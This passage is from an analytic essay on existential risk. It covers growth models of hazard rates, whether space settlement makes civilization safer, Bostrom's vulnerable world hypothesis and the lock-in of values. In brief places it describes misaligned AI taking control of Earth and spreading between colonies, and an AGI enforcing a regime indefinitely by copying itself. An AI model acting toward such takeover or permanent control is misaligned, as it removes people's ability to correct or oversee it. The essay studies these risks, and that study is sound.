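If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is too slow for permanent survival. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consuming more, and the hazard rate settles at a positive level. Under the best policy, the chance of permanent survival is therefore positive if and only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is greater than 1, and take 1.5 as a central estimate.

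The hazard rate rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution too. *Stagnation is the real risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that growth helps because the sooner people get richer, the sooner they will value life more and shift resources to safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with 2% growth a year, α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, starting in 1949. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2% a year and actual consumption by 0.8%, while the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. Over two centuries at these rates, potential consumption rises 55-fold, actual consumption rises fivefold, and the hazard rate falls by a little more than half. The chance of permanent survival from today is about 65%. A sudden jump forward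 of ten years' progress would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

The simulated planner makes no sacrifices for safety until the peak, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede is unappealing. They show that small changes to the hazard function can remove this feature without affecting the long run. The slow decline in the hazard rate is harder to fix. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asks why many graphs in an early draft cover hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually talk about the next 20 to 100. If the hazard rate takes 170 years to halve, growing wealth won't do much about a danger that arrives in the next 20.

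### How the correlation changes sign

Along a single path, consumption rises throughout, and value rises with it, but safety falls until the peak of the Kuznets curve and rises only after it. A study of a civilization's first few centuries of technological growth could therefore suggest the opposite of the relationship between value and safety that holds in later centuries.

Suppose two futures differ only in how fast technology grows. At a date before risk has peaked in either, the faster-growing future is richer and more dangerous. At a date long after risk has peaked in both, it is richer and safer. It is also more likely to survive over its whole history. The correlation between safety and value across these futures is therefore positive if safety means permanent survival, but it can be negative if safety means low risk in one early century.

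In the model, when γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually falls at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption. So if γ is the same everywhere, anything that speeds up long-run consumption growth, such as faster technological progress or cheaper safety, also makes the hazard rate fall faster.

Differences in patience have the opposite effect. At any level of technology, a planner who cares more about the future chooses a lower x, which means less risk and less consumption. If possible futures differed mainly in how patient their governments were, safer ones would tend to be poorer at any given level of technology. The sign of the correlation depends on whether futures differ more in patience or in technology and the cost of safety, which the model doesn't determine.

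A γ above 1 limits how much consumption alone can improve life. With the numbers in the simulation, a person's life today is already about two-thirds as good as unlimited consumption could make it. Growth can therefore raise value per person by at most about half, but it can have an enormous effect on how long civilization lasts. The linear and quadratic growth in value at the start of this section would need more people or some source of value other than consumption. If most value lies elsewhere, such as in knowledge or relationships, consumption is a poor measure of v.

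The value of the future can also affect safety directly. If people expect a better future, they have more to lose, so it is worth giving up more now to protect that future. With the simulation's parameters, once the planner has begun making sacrifices, a 10% increase in the expected value of civilization's future lowers today's hazard rate by about 7%. An announcement of faster future growth would therefore reduce risk before anybody became richer. This is one reason to expect a positive correlation between the value of the future and the chance of surviving to reach it, at least if people can tell which kind of future they are heading for and act on it. But the effect depends on the future's value to the people making decisions, and they may give no weight to most of what makes the distant future valuable.

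### When new inventions are the danger

Inventing a technology may be more dangerous than having it. If so, spending less time at each level of technology is not obviously an advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ.

Suppose policy doesn't change. If ζ is 1, growing twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk on the way to a given level stays the same. Jones's Russian roulette works this way, because firing the same number of shots in half the time doesn't change the chance of dying. If ζ is below 1, growing faster lowers the total risk. If ζ is 2, growing twice as fast doubles the total risk.

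Once a planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration in progress lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, but the planner responds by sacrificing more consumption to reduce the risk.

That generous threshold depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against ten experiments as easily as one, so it is cheaper to do them at the same time. Protective equipment doesn't offer that advantage because every laboratory needs it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model overemphasizes the wastewater case and is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk.

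Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claims have become more qualified since the early versions. A working paper, *Existential risk and growth* (2020), used a model without transition risk and concluded that accelerating growth during the time of perils raises risk at first but improves humanity's long-run chances. The 2024 version added transition risk, replaced a detailed model of research with the simpler one described here, and concluded that even people who care only about survival should often welcome technological progress. In December 2025, they published a further version on what rate of growth would minimize risk. They say this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high", and that society faces no tradeoff between consumption and survival when growth is below it.

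Growth could still be too fast. The new version explains, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business publication 2PM, that the safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate remains above zero if there is any state risk.

Suppose civilization has to pass through a range of technologies, and that doing so at its present speed carries a cumulative state risk of 0.04 and a transition risk of 0.01. Suppose also that the transition risk over the whole range is proportional to speed, as it is when ζ is 2. Doubling the speed lowers the total risk from 0.05 to its minimum of 0.04, but quadrupling it brings the total back to 0.05. If the state risk were instead 0.01 and the transition risk 0.04, the safest speed would be half the present one. The argument for acceleration therefore needs an estimate of how much of today's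 risk comes from existing technology, which the models don't include.

### Whether real societies would respond this way

An early draft by Aschenbrenner (2019) made the hazard rate proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety. Thorstad criticized the draft for making consumption the source of danger, objecting that technology drives most existential risk and that people don't become able to engineer a plague by consuming more.

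Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. It is at least a large improvement, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But the planner still has to reduce that risk by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. A discovery that lets a few people build a terrible weapon may remain dangerous however much everyone else is willing to give up.

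Thorstad also objects that societies supply too little safety. A country that pays to prevent an extinction receives only a small part of the benefit, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that real policy may be far from optimal and that this could weaken or even reverse their result. But they argue that slower growth would be safer only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of wealth.

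The simulation can give a rough idea of how much a failure to cooperate would matter. If the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each of which counted only the benefits to its own people, they would act as if extinction were one-twentieth as bad as it is. Risk would still follow a Kuznets curve, but the peak would come about a century later and be several times as high, and the chance of permanent survival would fall from 65% to a few percent. Growth would still be the way to safety, since stagnation would leave no chance of permanent survival. But better cooperation would do far more good than faster growth. The failure to cooperate lowers the chance of permanent survival by about sixty percentage points, while an acceleration equivalent to ten years of progress raises it by less than one point in the original simulation.

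Undersupply on this scale is plausible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk from AI, concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety and that current efforts are insufficient.

Another kind of policy failure could prevent the hazard rate from falling at all. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader repeats Carl Shulman's objection that countries, however rich they are, may develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The planner becomes more careful as wealth grows because the reward for taking risks is extra consumption, which matters less and less. If the reward is national survival, it matters more as people get richer, just as humanity's survival does, so wealth gives rival countries no particular reason to choose safety.

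Ben Snodin makes a more basic criticism of the draft's hazard function in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*. He calls it a vast simplification with little empirical evidence behind it, though he says it might turn out to be roughly right. Yet the values of ε and β largely determine humanity's prospects, even if people coordinate perfectly and don't discount the future. For example, if a society always spends the same share of its output on safety, the hazard rate falls to zero when ε is less than β and grows without limit when ε is greater.

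The newer model has the same weakness. It assumes that β is greater than α because otherwise civilization couldn't both survive and go on consuming, which is a reason to hope for this but not evidence of it. Historical data are also of little use for estimating these numbers, since nobody has observed an existential catastrophe.

A follow-up post, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, suggests giving fields such as AI and synthetic biology their own values of ε and β. This could change the conclusion considerably, because the hazards from different fields add up. If danger outgrows every affordable safeguard in even one field, permanent survival is impossible, even if all the others become safe. The average relationship between growth and safety could therefore look reassuring even when the outcome depends on the most dangerous field.

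### Growth against stagnation

Growth can be the better choice even if it is unlikely to lead to safety. Suppose that freezing technology today would leave an existential risk of 1% per century from nuclear weapons and other existing dangers, and that each century survived is worth v. The frozen future is then worth 99v. Suppose that growth would instead bring two centuries at 20% risk, followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. That future is worth about 6,400v, even if centuries never become more valuable. If growth leaves the risk at 20% forever, the future is worth 4v. Growth therefore has the higher expected value if its chance of leading to safety is above about 1.5%.

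Nearly all of the apparent strength of this argument for growth comes from the assumption that growth might make civilization a hundred times safer than a frozen one. If post-peril risk were 1%, the same as in the frozen future, growth would be worth only 65v even if it were certain to end the time of perils. Growth would then have to raise the value of a century by more than half to be worth the danger.

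The comparison is just as sensitive to the risk in the frozen future. If a frozen civilization could dismantle its most dangerous weapons and reduce its risk to 0.01%, its future would be worth 9,999v, and growth would have to make each century about 56% better to match it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, greater wealth can make individual lives only about 50% better than they are today, which is just short of that. Population growth could easily make up the difference, particularly if civilization spread to other planets.

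## Whether settling space makes a civilization safer as it grows

Settling other planets could make civilization both larger and safer. It would open up far more room and resources than Earth has. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in an estimate cited in Nautilus, puts the number of people who could live in the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way at about 10^46 per century. A catastrophe would also have to strike many places to end civilization. Sagan thought that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", simply to stay alive. If settlement does make civilization larger and safer, it makes the correlation between safety and value more positive.

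### Many places that must all fail

If a civilization has n settlements, each with a probability p of failing in a given century, and the failures are independent, the probability that all n fail in the same century is p^n. With p at 10%, the risk of extinction per century is 10% for a civilization on one planet, 1% on two, and 0.01% on four, which equals the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table.

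This works only if the survivors resettle the planets they lose. If they always do so within the century, a civilization of four settlements lasts 10,000 centuries on average. If they never do, it lasts about 20 centuries, compared with 10 for a single planet.

A civilization's safety also depends on whether anything could destroy every settlement at once. In the last column of this table, each settlement still has a 10% risk of failing, but a tenth of that risk comes from a cause that all the settlements share.

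| Settlements | Extinction risk per century if all failures are independent | Extinction risk per century if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% |

Adding settlements cannot bring the risk below the 1% that comes from a cause they all share. That shared cause makes four settlements only about ten times safer than one, instead of a thousand times, and cuts their expected future from 9,999 centuries to about 98.

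### Which dangers stop at one planet

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that settlement would protect people mainly against the smaller dangers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes. Removing all natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. Settlement might also help with climate change, a risk Ord puts at one in 1,000.

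Ord and many other pessimists attribute much of the remaining risk to engineered pandemics and to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad doubts that a few nearby colonies would reduce either risk much. An AI that could take control of all life on Earth could probably deal with some colonists on Mars, and a group that wanted to kill everyone with a pathogen might find a way to send it to other planets. Thorstad accepts Ćirković's point that a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star. But that kind of safety is many millennia away, and at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving the next two millennia.

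A response in The Space Review to one of settlement's critics is more hopeful. It concludes that any of five threats that could arise fairly soon could exterminate humanity if there were no space settlements, but that settlements would make most of these threats catastrophic rather than existential. This would require the settlements to survive without supplies from Earth and the disaster not to spread beyond Earth.

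Protection against natural risk becomes much more valuable once people have greatly reduced the dangers they create themselves. If human-made risk is 1% per century, removing a natural risk of 0.01% per century lengthens the expected future by about 1%. If human-made risk is also 0.01%, removing the natural risk doubles the expected future.

Natural risks give humanity good reason to leave Earth eventually but little reason to hurry. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of one in 100 million per year for extinction by asteroid. At that rate, humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving on Earth until the Sun makes it uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. By Ord's estimate, however, the natural risk over the next three centuries is only about 0.03%. If settling early raised the chance of a fatal war by even a tenth of a percentage point, and did nothing to reduce human-made dangers,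 waiting those three centuries would be safer.

### Whether distant societies would fight

Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks that settling space could make extinction more likely. In the Nautilus article, which summarizes a 2018 paper by Torres in the journal *Futures*, Torres predicts that natural selection, and above all people's use of technology to change their own bodies and brains, would eventually turn the inhabitants of different planets into different species. They would have their own languages, religions and ways of thinking, and would find it hard to understand or trust one another. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each would arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours would wonder whether it was preparing to attack them. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants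 peace.

On Earth, governments keep the peace among their citizens, and nuclear powers deter each other. Torres doubts that either method would work in space. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, which is close by astronomical standards, so a central government could not respond to a crisis there in time. Deterrence requires people to know who attacked them and to be able to strike back. Identifying the attacker would be hard if there were billions of civilizations, and new weapons might make retaliation impossible. In Torres's most extreme example, a suicidal cult uses a particle accelerator to destabilize empty space, which starts a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. Such a weapon would expose every settlement within its reach to the same risk.

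Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) is equally grim. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes Deudney's claim that "Space colonization is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided." Deudney expects space to favour attackers over defenders. He also fears that people would use asteroids as bombs. If the natural risk from asteroids is only one in a million per century, even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of being able to deflect them. The Space Review replies that asteroids make poor weapons, and an asteroid can hit only one planet anyway.

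According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney also worries that nobody could stop a distant colony from building a dangerous AI. This is probably a more serious problem than the asteroids, because an AI that could travel between planets might threaten all of them, and every new colony is another place where someone could build one.

Replying to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances with only what they could carry, while defenders could concentrate their forces and, if they were losing, destroy the resources the attackers wanted. Plunder would also make little sense when billions of stars were undefended. Some of the weapons Torres imagines may also be impossible. Just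 pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns could yield. The bubble of destruction would require empty space to be unstable, an idea Ćirković calls pure speculation.

Ćirković is less convincing when he predicts that future species will outgrow aggression because natural selection produced it. Fear alone can create a security dilemma, even between species that aren't aggressive. He also expects a species devoted to building spaceships to defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values, which looks very much like natural selection among civilizations.

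His point about distance is stronger. Signals take minutes to cross the inner Solar System, hours to reach the outer planets, and years or decades to reach the nearest stars. Ancient empires coped with comparable delays. Only settlements much farther away would have the communication problems that Torres describes. And if diversity leads to war, staying on Earth would not protect people, because technology will let them become just as different from one another while living within easy reach of each other's weapons.

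*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about Torres's paper, similarly argues that colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little reason to care what their neighbours 200 light years away are doing. It also points out that Torres's argument, on its most defensible reading, shows only that a catastrophic war can't be ruled out. That may be enough for Torres, who wants to choose the option with the best worst case, but it doesn't show whether futures with space settlement would on average be safer or more dangerous.

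Distance makes settlements hard to govern but also hard to destroy. The most dangerous period may therefore be the first, when people live on several planets of the Solar System. Those planets would be close enough for wars, pathogens and hostile AI to spread between them, and people might have settled them before learning to control any of these dangers. This possibility fits well with Deudney's view that humanity should first learn to regulate nuclear weapons and look after Earth. Ćirković's case is much stronger for settlements around many stars.

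Other intelligent species would complicate the choice of whether to settle space. Torres assumes that there are none capable of settling the universe. Ćirković replies that if such species exist, staying on Earth would leave them all the resources of space and make humanity an easy target for any that were hostile. Deudney has suggested that we see no aliens because those that expanded destroyed themselves and the rest wisely stayed at home. But we would also see none if intelligent life were very rare.

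### What happens to growth with a fixed hazard rate

In Tarsney's model of interstellar settlement, value eventually grows with the cube of time, while the hazard rate stays the same however many stars people have settled. With cubic growth, halving a low hazard rate makes the future about 16 times as valuable, so it matters a great deal whether settlement changes the rate.

If Ćirković is right, the hazard rate falls as settlements multiply, and a model with a fixed rate undervalues the future. If settlements fail independently, a few dozen of them make extinction almost impossible, and the main limit on the future's value is how long civilization can keep growing.

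Thorstad's position suggests that a fixed rate of risk may be roughly right for a long time, because settling space does little to reduce the largest risks. But at a fixed rate, growth that starts late is worth much less. If risk stayed at 20% per century for ten centuries before interstellar expansion began, civilization would have only an 11% chance of surviving to see it. Ord's one-in-six risk, if it continued every century, would be about 0.18% a year. That is 13 times the level below which Tarsney's cautious calculation favours reducing existential risk over improving public health. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth would last. Demographers' best models project a shrinking population, and a civilization would have to be very intent on expansion to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries.

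If Torres and Deudney are right, each new settlement adds to the danger. Suppose each century every settlement has a 10% chance of failing on its own and a 0.1% chance of doing something that destroys all the others too. Survivors resettle any lost planets. The last column counts one unit of value for each settlement in each century that civilization survives.

| Settlements | Extinction risk per century | Expected value of the future |
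|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 750 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 990 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 950 |

A civilization is safest with three settlements. With a hundred, it faces nearly as much risk as it would on a single planet, but each century it survives is worth a hundred times as much. Safety and value per century are therefore negatively correlated among futures with three or more settlements.

If each settlement has a 0.1% chance per century of ending the whole civilization, the value of the future is about the same with ten settlements as with a hundred. Civilization can expect about a thousand settlement-centuries before one of the settlements ends it, and expanding faster only uses them up sooner. If the risk instead stayed at 0.1% per century for civilization as a whole, and value grew with the cube of time, the future would be worth about six trillion units. Almost all of that value depends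 on the assumption that new settlements add no risk.

War could be worse still, because it takes two sides, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of settlements. If each pair had a 0.01% chance per century of starting a war that killed everyone, the future would be worth about 2,200 units with ten settlements but only about 160 with a hundred. These figures assume that every settlement is within reach of every other and that a war between any two could destroy them all. Ćirković's arguments about distance and defence make both conditions unlikely once people live around many stars.

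These calculations also treat every settlement as equally good. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Torres expects that someone in a large enough population would run simulations in which billions of conscious beings suffer. A settled universe might then be very hard to destroy and still be a bad place. Ćirković objects that Torres leaves out the good lives that simulations could contain. But if he is right that the species best at spreading would fill the universe with its own values, the quality of life there would depend on those values.

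## Safety bought with central control or fixed values

A civilization could also become very safe without leaving Earth. Someone might gain enough power to stop everyone else from destroying it, or the civilization might settle on one set of values and institutions and never let anyone change them. Its people would be hard to wipe out, but they might have little freedom or be permanently stuck with their ancestors' moral mistakes. If most safe futures are like this, safer futures tend to be worse.

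### Why safety might require control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Nearly everyone in this world would still refuse to blow up a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

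According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in this condition has three features:

- States can't watch their people closely enough to prevent every crime, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly condemns.
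- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the disaster happens | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
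| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance and enforceable regulation |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, so even people who cooperate well decide to use it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

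Miscalculations of the kind behind type 0 do happen. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would react. The Manhattan Project's scientists, however, had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

Bostrom thinks two changes together would protect civilization against most of these vulnerabilities. One is policing that can stop almost any individual or small group before they act. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The other change is global governance strong enough to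 prevent wars and arms races between great powers, and to make every state police its own people. If even one state refused, someone there could release a plague that killed billions.

The policing would have to be nearly perfect. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a technology that doesn't exist yet, so Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. He concludes that halving the number of would-be attackers would lower type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose there are 10,000 would-be attackers, and the number needed for a disaster is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands. Policing that stops 99% of them leaves 100 and prevents only about half of the disasters.

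Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom's hypothesis is also mainly about disasters that civilization could survive. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. If only one such disaster in 50 led to an existential catastrophe, a government that prevented one per century would save over a billion lives each century and lower the hazard rate by about two percentage points.

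### When one government's failure is everyone's

Central control helps most with disasters that any one reckless actor could cause. If 20 governments could each run an experiment that might destroy the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. A world government with the same judgement would have a 5% chance of making that mistake.

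Having many governments helps with a different kind of failure, in which a cruel ideology takes control of a government. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of this per century. With ten countries of equal population, on average one falls per century and a tenth of humanity suffers. Under one world government, there is a 10% chance that everyone suffers. The expected number of victims is the same at first, but the ten countries are much more likely to recover, because the other nine may defeat the cruel regime, take in refugees, or show its people that a better life is possible.

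Bostrom acknowledges this danger and calls a world government a "single point of failure". A world government captured by a bad ideology or a special interest might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could no longer escape bad policies by moving to another country.

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a totalitarian world government could last for a very long time. His 2008 book chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, is about regimes like those of twentieth-century Russia, Germany and China, which together killed more than 100 million civilians. According to Caplan, as summarized in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, such regimes have ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders made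 them less totalitarian.

In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan explains why totalitarian regimes struggle to choose successors who will preserve them. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals, but what those leaders see there demoralizes them. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the great technological danger.

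On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. *Stable totalitarianism*, the 80,000 Hours overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem somewhat below the most pressing ones because such a regime would require several unlikely steps.

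A totalitarian world might not even be especially safe. According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which contains Caplan's chapter, he thinks totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters, though they may be better at dealing with the ones they take seriously. Poor foresight would be a particular weakness against type 0 vulnerabilities, where the whole problem is noticing the danger.

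Repression could also create more people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalizes more people, and their radicalization seems to justify more surveillance.

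His evidence comes mostly from a novel, but the mechanism is plausible. In the example with 10,000 would-be attackers, if repression multiplied their number by ten, police who stopped 99% would still miss 1,000. Policing would then prevent a quarter of the disasters instead of half, so radicalization would have to be even more severe to cancel the whole benefit of very good policing.

Stronger policing at home could also make wars more dangerous if it came without global governance. As Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax and conscript people and spread propaganda. A world of ten efficient police states might have fewer terrorists than today's world but a greater risk of nuclear war.

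### How values and institutions could become permanent

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power for a very long time. It can happen without a tyrant, for example through a constitution that nobody could amend, even if everyone had once voted for it.

A good reason to want some kind of lock-in is that a long future needs protections that last as long as it does. If risk were normally 0.01% per century but returned to 20% in the one century in a thousand when protections lapsed, average risk would be about 0.03% per century, three times the normal level. A civilization with fixed institutions would avoid revolutions by reckless leaders and would not gradually forget why it had banned a weapon.

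*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article published by Forethought, describes two ways lock-in could happen. One involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the article argues that an AGI system given the job of enforcing a constitution could do so indefinitely. It could store exact copies of itself in many places and reload the originals to check that its goals hadn't changed. A regime with such a system would never need a new generation of enforcers, which would solve Caplan's problem of succession.

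The other way is to divide up space. If Ćirković is right that settled planetary systems would be easy to defend, whichever groups first settle the stars could keep them forever, along with their values and forms of government. Distance would make their settlements hard for outsiders to reform as well as to destroy. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this permanent control as a likely kind of lock-in.

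MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that several plausible near-term events would have lasting and predictable effects on the value of the future, according to the index to Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025). It disputes the view that nothing short of extinction is likely to have permanent effects, which some people hold because dictatorships and even dominant cultures have always faded in the end. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who seizes power for ten years, uses them to secure another 20, and within that time gains an AGI that can make the regime permanent. According to the article, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

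A regime could keep its enforcers loyal by copying AI systems, but it may not be able to foresee every problem its rules would have to handle over a million years. A system that interpreted its constitution too rigidly might fail to respond to a new danger, while one that interpreted it flexibly might drift from its original purpose.

If lock-in works, it preserves moral errors as well as protections. A civilization that had fixed its laws three centuries ago might still practise slavery. Suppose a civilization faces a risk of 0.01% per century, and a moral error reduces the value of each century from v to 0.1v. Suppose also that in each century people have some chance of discovering the error and correcting it permanently.

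| Chance of correcting the error per century | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000v |
| 0.01% | 5,500v |
| 1% | 9,910v |

Even a very small chance of correction per century can justify some extra risk, because a civilization may have so many centuries in which to correct its error. If an open civilization has a 1% chance of correcting its error per century and a risk of 0.05%, its future is worth about 1,900v, nearly twice as much as the locked-in future in the first row, which has a fifth of the risk. At a risk of 0.1%, however, the open future would be worth slightly less than the locked-in one.

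Openness also allows good values to decay. Suppose each century of a civilization's future is initially worth v, with a 1% chance per century of a permanent decline to 0.1v. That future is worth about 1,090v, whereas locking in its initial values would make it worth 9,999v. The argument against lock-in is therefore strong only if present values are seriously mistaken and people are more likely to correct them than to make them worse.

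A civilization could also lock in a protection against catastrophe without locking in everything else. It might permanently ban engineered plagues, for example, while leaving people free to change their laws, religions and economies. They could then still correct most of their moral errors. The ban might be a mistake, perhaps because the research it prevented could have cured diseases, but the loss would usually be much smaller than from locking in everything.

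Bostrom's argument supports only this narrower kind of control: policing that can reliably stop acts almost everyone condemns, and governance that can resolve conflicts that might otherwise devastate civilization. It doesn't require a government that can make states cooperate on anything else. He also suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must approve its use beforehand and officials see only the information they need.

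A narrow purpose may require broad powers. A system that can detect someone making a weapon in a kitchen can also detect someone writing a pamphlet there. Bostrom admits that building such a system risks creating "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody uses it fully at first. He replies that waiting may be worse, because a government that builds one in a panic after an attack is likely to take less care.

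### How much value safety is worth

In the Simple Model, permanently lowering the risk from 1% to 0.01% per century raises the value of the future from 99v to 9,999v. The change is therefore worth making even if it reduces the value of each century to about 1% of its former level.

| Risk per century after the change | Expected length of the future | Share of the original value that each century must keep |
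|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 99 centuries | 100% |
| 0.5% | 199 centuries | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 10% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 centuries | 1% |

The last row implies that a bleak police state could be better than a free civilization, which may seem absurd. This follows from adding up value across centuries, so that a hundred bleak centuries can outweigh one excellent one. Someone who thinks no number of barely worthwhile centuries could make up for losing an excellent one will reject the trade however much safety it brings.

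The result also depends on the reduction in risk being permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where it is temporary. Advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would eliminate it. But the government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

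The article separates the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and P₁ is the chance with it. K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding average values of the future if civilization avoids catastrophe. If K₀ is 100, the world government adds one unit of value through safety and removes five through lower quality, a net loss of four. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this case to criticize Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

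The conclusion changes if the bioweapons remain dangerous. Suppose that without a world government the 1% risk would return every century, and that nearly all the value of the future lies beyond the dangerous period. An ungoverned civilization would then have a 94% chance of surviving six centuries, so accepting a 5% loss of value to avoid the danger would be slightly better. The case against the world government therefore depends on the threat passing, or on people finding another defence, within about 500 years.

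A narrower measure could be better than either choice. Suppose a treaty on dangerous biological materials halved the risk for this century and made a surviving future 0.1% less valuable. The expected value would then be 99.4 on the same scale, compared with 99 if people did nothing and 95 under the world government.

If the value of a century becomes negative, greater safety makes the future worse. Suppose a regime faces a 0.01% risk per century, and each century under it is worth −0.01v because suffering slightly outweighs everything good. Its future is worth about −100v, which is roughly as bad as the original future was good. With a 1% risk per century, the same regime would do a hundredth as much harm, because it would probably end much sooner.

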